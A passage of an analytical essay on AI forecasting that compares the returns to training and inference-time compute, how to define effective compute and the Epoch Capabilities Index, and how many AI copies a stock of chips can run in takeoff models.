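| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The last column flatters parallel attempts, because it counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. In practice a developer would need a selector that always recognises the right answer. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so for the last two columns an answer counts as a success if it scores above the median.)

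Short attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three benchmarks, the model works with tools over many turns, and an attempt with too few tokens makes little progress. On FrontierMath, splitting the token budget across attempts helped only at 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newest models still did better with one long attempt.

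### Why returns are usually logarithmic

Repeated attempts offer a simple explanation of why a benchmark score can rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, it needs about 1/p tries. Suppose a benchmark has as many tasks with p between 1/10 and 1/100 as between 1/100 and 1/1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve about the same number of extra tasks, so the score rises by about the same amount. The line flattens once the model has practically no chance of solving the remaining tasks.

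*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a similar toy model for games. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of the numbers and so wins two-thirds of the time, whether the players draw 2 and 1 or 2,000 and 1,000. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a board game in which players race to connect opposite sides, and found that a program with twice its opponent's compute also won about two-thirds of its games, though Jones thought the match with the toy model might be a coincidence.

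A model that tries an approach, checks it and starts again within a long chain of reasoning is doing something similar to making independent tries, though its tries are not independent. Measured returns to longer reasoning are also often close to logarithmic. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reports that 100 times more inference-time compute commonly raises a score from 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. This held for o1 on the AIME, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME, and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. Ord also notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark improve more slowly or level off below 80%.

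### Measuring the exchange rate

To compare training with inference-time compute, a modeller has to hold the score fixed. The research organisation METR (2026) defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least that a model has to spend to reach a chosen score. If a model with a tenth of the training compute needs k more OOMs of inference-time compute to reach that score, the exchange rate is k. In the simplest case, the score rises with the logarithm of both:

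score = a + b log T + c log I

Let T be training compute and I be inference-time compute per task. The coefficients b and c measure how much the score rises with T and I respectively, and k measures how much extra I is needed to make up for a reduction in T at a fixed score. Here k equals b/c at every score, so a single constant describes the trade-off. This holds only for scores the model can reach with a finite amount of inference compute. Where the model's curve levels off, c falls towards zero and k grows without limit.

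Jones measured the rate for Hex by varying how many positions a trained program could search before each move. Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less search, so k was about 1.2. Jones had thought of inference-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones later reasoned that search has to improve only one move, whereas training has to improve play in every position. At this rate, 100 times more training is worth 15 × 15 = 225 times more search. Ord cites Jones for a figure of about 1,000 instead of 225, which is another reason to doubt Ord's millionfold estimate for RL.

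In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared five techniques, including pruning (removing parts of a network), tree search and repeated sampling. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude (OOM) of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other. For AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many candidate solutions, k was about 1.5. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a much wider range for tasks with easy, reliable checks, such as formal proofs, where six extra OOMs of inference-time compute might replace three OOMs of training.

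Snell and colleagues compared a small model that had extra inference-time compute with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Making a model M times bigger, with the same training data, therefore multiplies both costs by M. A developer that keeps the small model can put the savings into inference instead, and so multiply its inference-time compute by

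M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number used to pretrain it. With M = 14, a developer's compute budget allows about 258 times as much inference-time compute per question if it expects light use (R = 0.16), but only about 16 times as much if it expects heavy use (R = 22). A company that ran automated researchers around the clock would probably be closer to the heavy-use case.

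Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra inference-time compute usually did better, especially when the model would get little use. On the hardest questions, the bigger model did better, and no way of using inference-time compute helped the small one much. They concluded that inference-time and pretraining compute are not interchangeable one for one.

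All three studies predate the public release of reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected public test results for recent models and grouped the models by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate k as 1.4, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14 for a tenfold difference in training compute, which makes k about 1.2.

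Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a bigger model uses more operations per token. Suppose a developer uses ten times more training compute to raise both model size and data by a factor of 3.2. Each token then takes 3.2 times as many operations to generate. The smaller model would generate 14 times as many tokens but use only about 4.5 times as many operations, so k would fall to about 0.7. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate also relies on outside guesses of training compute for many of the models, and differences in algorithms may account for some of the gap.

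The same analysis compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every amount of reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests conversations with tool use, the smaller model gained more. The larger model mostly gained more on harder benchmarks, so the amount of extra reasoning the smaller one would need to catch up depends on the test.

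How efficiently reasoning models use inference-time compute also depends on the format of the question. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary models with models trained on reasoning chains from other systems. The reasoning models' answers were 7 to 15 times longer. On open-ended questions, they were about as accurate as the best ordinary models for the same inference-time compute, but on multiple-choice questions they fell well behind at most sizes. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model on multiple-choice questions while using a fifth of the training compute.

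### Where the first reasoning gains came from

Because RL makes longer chains of thought useful, it is hard to say how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from training and how much from the extra tokens. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking". They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

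Ho and Berg expressed each improvement as the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the total gain came from moving from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and they credited this half to reasoning training. The other half came from turning on extended thinking, and they credited it to longer reasoning. They called the estimate highly uncertain, partly because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Some of the gain they credited to training therefore came with extra inference-time compute.

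In October 2025, Ord reanalysed the same data to correct for this. On MATH level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used, and the points lay close to a straight line. Ord extended the line down to the number of tokens 3.5 Sonnet had used to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would have scored with equally short answers. This estimate was 6 percentage points above 3.5 Sonnet's actual score, and Ord credited those 6 points to RL. The longest reasoning chains, which used about 30 times as many tokens, added another 28 points, so longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the 34-point gain.

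| Benchmark | Gain at equal token count (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is an improvement, since a fair test of training has to hold the number of tokens constant. But the results cover one pair of models and three benchmarks, all with definite right answers. Ord also had to assume that 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7 Sonnet, although any other improvements in 3.7 Sonnet would make RL's share even smaller. A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, which matters most for the Mock AIME, but Ord reports that an S-shaped curve still gives RL the smaller share.

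A bigger problem is that Ord's method credits all 28 points to longer reasoning, though RL taught the model to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing from reasoning chains 30 times longer. Adding RL first and longer chains second gives RL 6 points and longer chains 28. Adding them in the opposite order gives longer chains nothing and RL all 34. Averaging the two orders gives RL 20 points and longer chains 14. Ord's percentages are therefore a good estimate of how much of the improvement requires users to pay for more tokens, but not of what would have happened without RL.

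They also describe only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord pointed out that how ten times more RL changes the whole curve of score against tokens would be more important to know, and that outsiders lack the data to measure this.

### How training raises the ceiling

The main reply to Ord is that more training raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. One forecaster made this case with METR's data on GPT-5. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR plotted this against the amount spent running each model. GPT-4o levelled off at about ten minutes, while GPT-5 passed two hours at its highest budget.

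On ten-minute tasks, METR's curves show GPT-5 costing slightly more than GPT-4o, so a comparison on those tasks alone would suggest that GPT-5's training saved no inference-time compute. But GPT-4o's curve goes flat, so no practical amount of extra thinking would bring it level with GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. The forecaster put the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. By Ord's conversions, that should equal six extra orders of magnitude of inference-time compute if the gain came from pretraining, or two if it came from RL, but neither figure fits GPT-4o's flat curve.

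Commenters on the essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use ...* discuss a flaw in METR's curves. The curves show what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off at a given budget, so an agent that finishes its work near the end of a long budget looks worse at small budgets than it would if it had planned for them. This probably makes GPT-5 look too expensive on short tasks, but it does little to explain why GPT-4o stopped improving.

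A flat curve for one attempt also doesn't rule out gains from many attempts. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that performance on a single attempt typically levels off as the attempt runs longer, but that a program controlling the model can get past this by running many shorter, independent attempts. If GPT-4o had one chance in 10,000 of completing a two-hour task, about 10,000 attempts and a reliable checker would probably be enough. For most two-hour tasks, such a checker doesn't exist, and hiring a person would be cheaper.

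More recent results support the idea of a rising ceiling. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. That comparison used only 12 problems, so they also looked at six benchmarks task by task. On all six, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks, counting only those a model solved in at least two attempts, so they were not just solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. They did use significantly fewer tokens on four of the six, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

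These comparisons are between model generations, so they include better data and algorithms as well as more training compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same limit in 19 open reasoning models. On easier maths tests, accuracy levelled off below 10^16 FLOP of inference-time compute. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, it levelled off much later, but extra compute could not help models solve problems that were too hard for them.

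Ord and these critics agree on at least two points. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding inference-time compute is often more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve, and that RL helps with new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. But before the RL training, the model could not have solved some of those new tasks with any inference budget.

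### Longer tasks and more thinking per task

Harder tasks often need more tokens because they involve more work, just as a person costs about twice as much for a project that takes twice as long. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use ...* argues that an AI agent's costs also rise roughly in line with the length of the task up to a point, after which each further increase in length takes disproportionately more compute. Better models reach that point at longer task lengths. On this view, a rising token bill is a sign of inference scaling only if the AI's cost is also rising relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

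AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to complete a task tended to increase with the time people need for it, though with a lot of variation. Part of the increase in token use since 2024 may therefore reflect longer tasks.

The essay *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...* tests whether higher spending explains the growth in METR's time horizons. It caps what an AI may spend on each task at a fraction of the human cost. Even when the cap is 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons grow almost as fast. This is evidence that recent progress didn't come mainly from spending more relative to human labour, at least on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The result is compatible with Ord's split for Claude, because 30 times more tokens can still be cheap compared with a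 person's time.

### Why one constant misleads a takeoff model

The measured exchange rates are similar, at about 1.2 for Hex, 1.5 for AlphaCode and 1.2 to 1.4 for GPQA Diamond, but each holds only for scores that the weaker system could reach by thinking longer. Outside that range, there is no finite exchange rate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a related result in a simplified mathematical model, where generating more answers and letting a judge choose among them is a better use of compute than more training if the judge is good and the task is easy, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

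A more realistic version of the earlier equation would add a ceiling:

score = the lower of (a + b log T + c log I) and H(T, d)

H is the highest score that extra thinking can achieve. It rises with training compute T and falls with task difficulty d. The exchange rate is still b/c until the score reaches H, after which only more training can improve the score.

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and gives it 1,000 times more inference-time compute. With a constant k of 1.2, the three extra OOMs count as 2.5 OOMs of training, so a takeoff model would treat the system as if it had been trained with 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That may be reasonable for tasks the system already solves occasionally, but the extra compute adds nothing on tasks beyond its ceiling. Takeoff depends on when AI becomes able to do tasks it can't do yet, so a constant rate is least reliable for the tasks that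 matter most. GATE limits the error by capping the total benefit at a few OOMs, but it uses the same cap for every task.

The ceiling also moves over time. AISI reports that until late 2025 many models levelled off quickly on cybersecurity tasks, so a bigger budget mostly raised the cost. Since November 2025, newer models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Ruiloba Portilla likewise found that the most useful number of tokens had generally grown on three of four benchmarks, though returns still diminished in every period. The number of tokens needed for a fixed score can also fall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December. An exchange rate estimated from one generation of models therefore may not hold for the next.

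## Redefining effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains software efficiency, the S in the formula E = S × C, with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm moves the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain in S. This method requires a single curve for each algorithm, but a reasoning model doesn't have one, because its score also depends on how much RL it went through and how long it thinks.

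### Three inputs and a benchmark

A fuller formula for a model's score is

score = F(P, R, I, b)

P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, I is inference-time compute per task, and b is the benchmark. The algorithms and training data determine the shape of F. F is not a sum of separate terms for P, R and I, because better pretraining increases the gain from RL, and RL makes longer thinking useful.

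Effective compute still has a meaning if the modeller chooses a reference. Let F₀ be the score of an ordinary model from the base year, with no reasoning training and answers of the usual length. The effective compute of a newer model is the amount E of pretraining compute that the ordinary model would need to match it:

F₀(E, b) = F(P, R, I, b)

Effective compute now depends on the thinking budget and the benchmark as well as on training. To say that one model has ten times the effective compute of another, a modeller has to state the benchmark used and each model's thinking budget per task. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would look nearly equal if compared by cost on METR's ten-minute tasks, but they are far apart on two-hour tasks.

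Many combinations of training compute and thinking give the same benchmark score. Ruiloba Portilla plotted these combinations for several benchmarks and found that they roughly form an L. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score. Along either arm of the L, more of one input no longer makes up for less of the other.

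Even the best way to use P depends on I. Developers usually start from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which divides pretraining compute between model size and data to make text prediction as accurate as possible. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a joint law for pretraining and repeated sampling, using more than 100 models trained at 12 levels of compute. Under this law, if a developer knows that it will sample many answers to each question, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more data. A smaller model uses less compute per answer, so it can produce more answers with the same total. Shen and colleagues found that the best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule, but their chess experiments varied RL compute and not the number of attempts at test time. Two developers could therefore both use the same P well and end up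 with models that each perform better at a different amount of test-time compute.

### Ho and Berg's compute-equivalent gain

*Compute-equivalent gain* is the usual unit for comparing improvements in AI software. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced it for improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts or access to tools. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. The gain is defined relative to a family of models, because families differ in how much they benefit from more compute.

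Ho and Berg of Epoch AI used this method for their 2025 estimates of the gains from reasoning. They collected training compute and benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve from compute to score. They then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. For o1, they used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to its score and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, they estimated that OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1 without reasoning.

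The shape of the curve has a large effect on the answer. If p is the share of questions a model answers correctly, its odds of success are p/(1 − p). On the most common S-shaped curve, the odds rise as a power a of compute, so

gain = (odds of the reasoning model / odds of the ordinary model)^(1/a)

If ten times more pretraining compute triples the odds of a correct answer, and the ordinary model scores 50%, then a reasoning model that scores 75% has an effective-compute gain of 10. A score of 90% corresponds to a gain of 100, and 96.4% to a gain of 1,000. Near the top of a benchmark, a few percentage points change the gain by an order of magnitude. On the same illustrative curve, o1's AIME scores of 74% with one attempt and 93% with the best of 1,000 attempts differ by a factor of 25 in effective compute, though the weights are identical.

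Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of maths problems and for several other models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the gain was four times as large on the Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so extra training compute explains little of the gain.

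About 10% of the benchmarks with scores for both reasoning and non-reasoning models showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a creative writing test showed little or no improvement. On such tasks the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1, and it falls below 1 if the reasoning model does worse.

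Ho and Berg called several parts of their own method suspicious. Larger thinking budgets produced larger gains, so the tenfold figure depends on the thinking budget as well as the training. The GPT models on the curve differ in their algorithms as well as their compute. Some of the improvement along the curve came from better algorithms, so treating it all as the result of compute overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The pairs are partly guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For very large gains, the implied training run would be impossible because there is not enough text to pretrain on.

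The choice of benchmarks probably biases the estimate upwards, because most of them consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, where reasoning models do best. Ho and Berg still considered the results fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. That is a reasonable reading, but the estimate's range spans two orders of magnitude, which makes it a weak basis for a parameter in a takeoff model.

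The gain may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a gain over the older LSTM of 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and became important only around the scale of GPT-4. If so, the gain of about 10x applies to models of roughly GPT-4o's size, and could be quite different for later models.

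### Three ways to count the same gain

A modeller who accepts the tenfold estimate still has to decide how to include it. They can add it to S as a one-time jump in software efficiency, add it to C by converting RL and thinking into an equivalent amount of training compute, or keep P, R and I separate and forecast each one. All three approaches fit the past equally well but give different forecasts.

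Suppose a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year without reasoning, from 4x more training compute and 2.5x better algorithms. In one year, reasoning adds another factor of ten, which for simplicity comes entirely from using 30 times more tokens per task. The table shows each method's forecast for the next three years. It includes the common mistake of treating the jump as part of the normal trend in S.

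| Where the modeller puts the gain | Assumption about the next three years | Forecast growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump in S | Reasoning adds nothing more | 1,000x |
| Yearly trend in S | Reasoning adds another 10x every year | 1,000,000x |
| Extra compute | Tokens per task grow 4x a year, with the same proportional returns | About 17,000x |
| Separate input | The same growth in tokens, but thinking helps only up to a ceiling | About 17,000x on tasks below the ceiling, 1,000x on tasks above it |

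The figure of 17,000 includes growth in tokens, which increase by a factor of 4³ = 64 over three years. If a 30-fold increase in tokens counts as one order of magnitude, a 64-fold increase counts as log 64 / log 30 = 1.22 orders of magnitude, or about 17x. Multiplying this by the 1,000x from other sources gives about 17,000x.

Epoch AI classes reasoning models as software progress, which is the natural choice while the extra training uses little compute. Estimates of S that include these gains are much higher than the older standard estimate of about 3x a year, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and estimates 16x to 60x a year. Reasoning explains only part of the difference, because the two estimates also measure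 capability differently. But a modeller who extended the 60x rate for a decade would be assuming a new innovation as large as reasoning every year or so.

Estimates of S become absurd when C leaves out what distinguishes two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain were a trend, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year. In its essay, Epoch AI reports this figure as an obvious outlier. Its best guess is about 10x a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and it acknowledges that no existing estimate fully captures post-training progress.

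Some writers would keep reasoning out of S altogether. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, puts RL and long reasoning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". It also warns against counting one improvement twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers work to keep them all busy, an analyst might count the chips as compute growth and the engineers' work as algorithmic progress, though the company has gained only the computation the chips provide.

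The same mistake is easy to make with reasoning. GATE already has a separate term that converts extra runtime compute into training compute. A modeller who also raised S tenfold, based on scores that models achieved with long chains of reasoning, would count the benefit of those chains twice. To avoid this, modellers have to estimate S from comparisons at a fixed number of tokens, and few such comparisons exist.

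Modelling the inputs separately fits the evidence best, because it allows for ceilings and for limits on RL growth. It also needs the most data, since the modeller has to estimate how each input affects the score and the other inputs. The leading companies publish almost none of that data. For a forecast of a year or two, a one-time jump in S is a defensible simplification, as long as the modeller doesn't also raise the growth rate of S.

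### From effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The AI Futures Project has partly moved away from effective compute. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In a 2026 update, the project's website began to show the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead. The forecasters explained that effective compute needs a measure of capability anyway, because software efficiency is measured by how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. They added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

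The ECI is a score that Epoch AI calculates from benchmark results alone, with no information about compute or release dates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a formula from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ECI − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model whose ECI equals D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The statistical fit estimates ECI, D and α together, and Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same ECI gain can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. Between 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

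To connect the index with its older equations, the AI Futures Project assumes a straight line between ECI and the logarithm of effective compute. It fixes the line with two current values, an ECI of 161 and growth of 15 points a year:

ECI = 161 + (15/g) × log₁₀(E / E_now)

E_now is today's effective compute, and g is its current growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is 1 and each tenfold increase corresponds to 15 ECI points. An ECI of 176 then means ten times today's effective compute, and an ECI of 191 means a hundred times.

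But nobody knows g. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts recent growth at about 10x a year. A different estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI. It compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, so that the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each factor of e in compute, or 0.39 units for each factor of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 9.2 ECI points. If the index is rising by 15 points a year, effective compute must be growing by 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 43x, a year.

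| | If E grows 10x a year | If E grows 43x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each tenfold increase in E | 15 | 9.2 |
| Points a year from 4x growth in training compute | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Points a year from software | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Total points a year if compute growth falls to 2x | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Total points a year if software progress doubles in speed | 21.0 | 24.5 |

If everything keeps growing at its current rate, both versions add 30 points in two years, so the choice between them matters only when growth rates change, as they do in a takeoff. With the higher g, software accounts for more of today's progress, so automating software research speeds up capability more and a shortage of chips slows it less.

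The figures in both columns are uncertain. The three Llama generations, all released before reasoning models, gave values between 6.6 and 11 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, so the conversion from the paper's scale is approximate. The straight line is also an assumption. If new algorithms benefit more from compute than old ones did, a tenfold increase will add more points in future.

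The mapping also allows a rough check on Ho and Berg's estimate. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-4o's November 2024 version has an ECI of 129.4 and o1 has an ECI of 142.7. This 13.3-point difference corresponds to 7.7 times more effective compute if each tenfold increase adds 15 points, and 28 times more if it adds 9.2 points. Both figures fall within Ho and Berg's range of 1x to 100x, but they are not independent evidence, because GPQA Diamond and the two maths tests are also part of the index.

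### Thinking budgets in the index

The ECI avoids the problem of measuring training compute, but it does not record how much a model thinks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and takes a model's highest score on each across all settings, including thinking effort. A model's ECI can therefore combine a run that used little compute on one benchmark with a run that used a great deal on another. In the formula F(P, R, I, b), the index uses the best available I for each b and then discards the value of I.

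Epoch AI used to score different thinking budgets separately. Its *Claude Opus 4.1 (27k thinking)* (2025) gives the model an ECI of 141 with up to 27,000 reasoning tokens. The current data have one entry for Claude Opus 4.1, at 144.4. Epoch has since changed the benchmarks and the statistical method, so the difference does not measure the value of a larger budget.

Some differences in budget remain visible because companies sell the higher-budget versions under separate names. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more compute for each answer than the standard versions. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On the AI Futures Project's line, those three points would count as 1.6 to 2.1 times more effective compute, depending on g, even though Pro uses its extra compute when people run the model. If OpenAI had offered Pro as a setting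 of GPT-5.5, Epoch's rule would have merged the two into one entry.

If developers test each new generation with larger maximum inference budgets, part of the 15 points a year comes from using more compute on each task. The straight-line mapping counts that part as growth in effective compute. A takeoff model would then treat it like a better algorithm that every copy of the model can use without extra compute, even though each copy needs extra compute to think for longer. Two models with the same ECI can also differ greatly in cost. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on how much inference compute the tests use, which often differs from what people use in practice, and that their framework omits speed and price.

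Benchmarks can also understate the value of a larger inference budget. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers two models with equal effective training compute, one of which has an exponentially growing inference budget. Because no score can exceed 100%, the gap between them on any one benchmark eventually closes, however much more one developer spends. But a developer can also use a growing budget to complete more tasks with the same amount of thinking on each, which benchmark scores don't measure.

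A single index also combines skills that matter differently for takeoff. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, than expected from their overall capability, and lower on GeoBench. Two models with the same ECI may therefore differ in how much they can speed up AI research.

Epoch could report an ECI for each of several fixed budgets, such as $1, $10 and $100 a task. A modeller could then estimate effective compute at the budget an automated researcher would have. The obstacle is a lack of data. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model would need at least four such scores at each budget. Many of the scores come from outside leaderboards and developers' announcements, which often cover only one or two settings per model.

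## How many AI copies can be run

Takeoff models estimate AI research labour from "copies runnable", the number of human-equivalent AI workers that a given stock of chips can run at once. Tadepalli compares improvements in running efficiency to population growth, because only they can increase the AI workforce when the stock of chips is fixed.

The number of AI copies also limits how much a developer gains from automating more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labour the chips can supply, measured in researchers. Total research labour can't exceed L + X, and it reaches that maximum once AI can do a share X/(L + X) of the tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 AI workers reaches its maximum, twice its original labour, when AI can do 50% of the tasks. Automating the other half would add nothing, because the same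 compute would be spread over more work. With enough chips for a million AI workers, the share is 99.9%, so AI's range of skills limits progress until almost every task is automated.

### The training cluster as a workforce

Older estimates of how many AI copies can be run start from the chips that trained the model. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated that a company able to train a frontier model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, each writing about ten words a second.

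A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating a token takes about 2N. If training lasts t seconds and each copy writes r tokens a second, then

copies = (6ND / t) / (2N × r) = 3D / (t × r)

The size of the model cancels out of the estimate. After a 100-day training run on 14.8 trillion tokens, the number used for DeepSeek-V3, the same chips could run about 510,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. This optimistically assumes that the chips do as many operations per second when they generate text as when they train.

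The number of AI copies a developer can run rises as training runs grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times as much training compute makes the model ten times bigger and trains it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, so the chips used for training can run ten times as many copies. If training compute grows 4x a year, this takes a little over three years. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years, assuming that developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than to run each one faster.

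Eth and Davidson compared this with the human workforce. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did AI software research, and only a small minority worked on frontier capabilities. Millions of AI systems as good as top researchers would be a far larger workforce. They guessed that the doubling time of software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months.

Eth and Davidson also described how reasoning could make this estimate too high. The first AI systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expected this phase to be short because they estimated that the efficiency of running models was doubling about every six months, the midpoint between an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency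 and a four-month halving time for the cost of running models.

Removing a thousandfold disadvantage takes ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months. At one or two months per doubling, it would take 10 to 20 months, but that faster rate depends on a huge AI workforce the developer doesn't yet have.

### Counting copies when thinking varies

A revised calculation makes the amount of thinking explicit:

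copies = (F × u) / (f × r)

F is the peak speed of the chips available for inference, in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. The compute per token is f, and r is now the number of tokens per second needed to do one person's work.

As an illustration, let F be 10^21 FLOP per second, roughly the peak of a million H100 chips. Let f be 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which corresponds to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If r is 10 and utilisation is 100%, the chips can run

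10^21 / (2 × 10^11 × 10) = 5 × 10^8 workers

If the same work takes 30 times more tokens, r is 300 and the number falls from 500 million to about 17 million. A factor of 30 is realistic because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest reasoning chains were about that much longer than its predecessor's answers. The formula measures how much work the copies can do, but not how fast any one copy can think, because a worker that needs 300 tokens a second could be several streams of text running in parallel.

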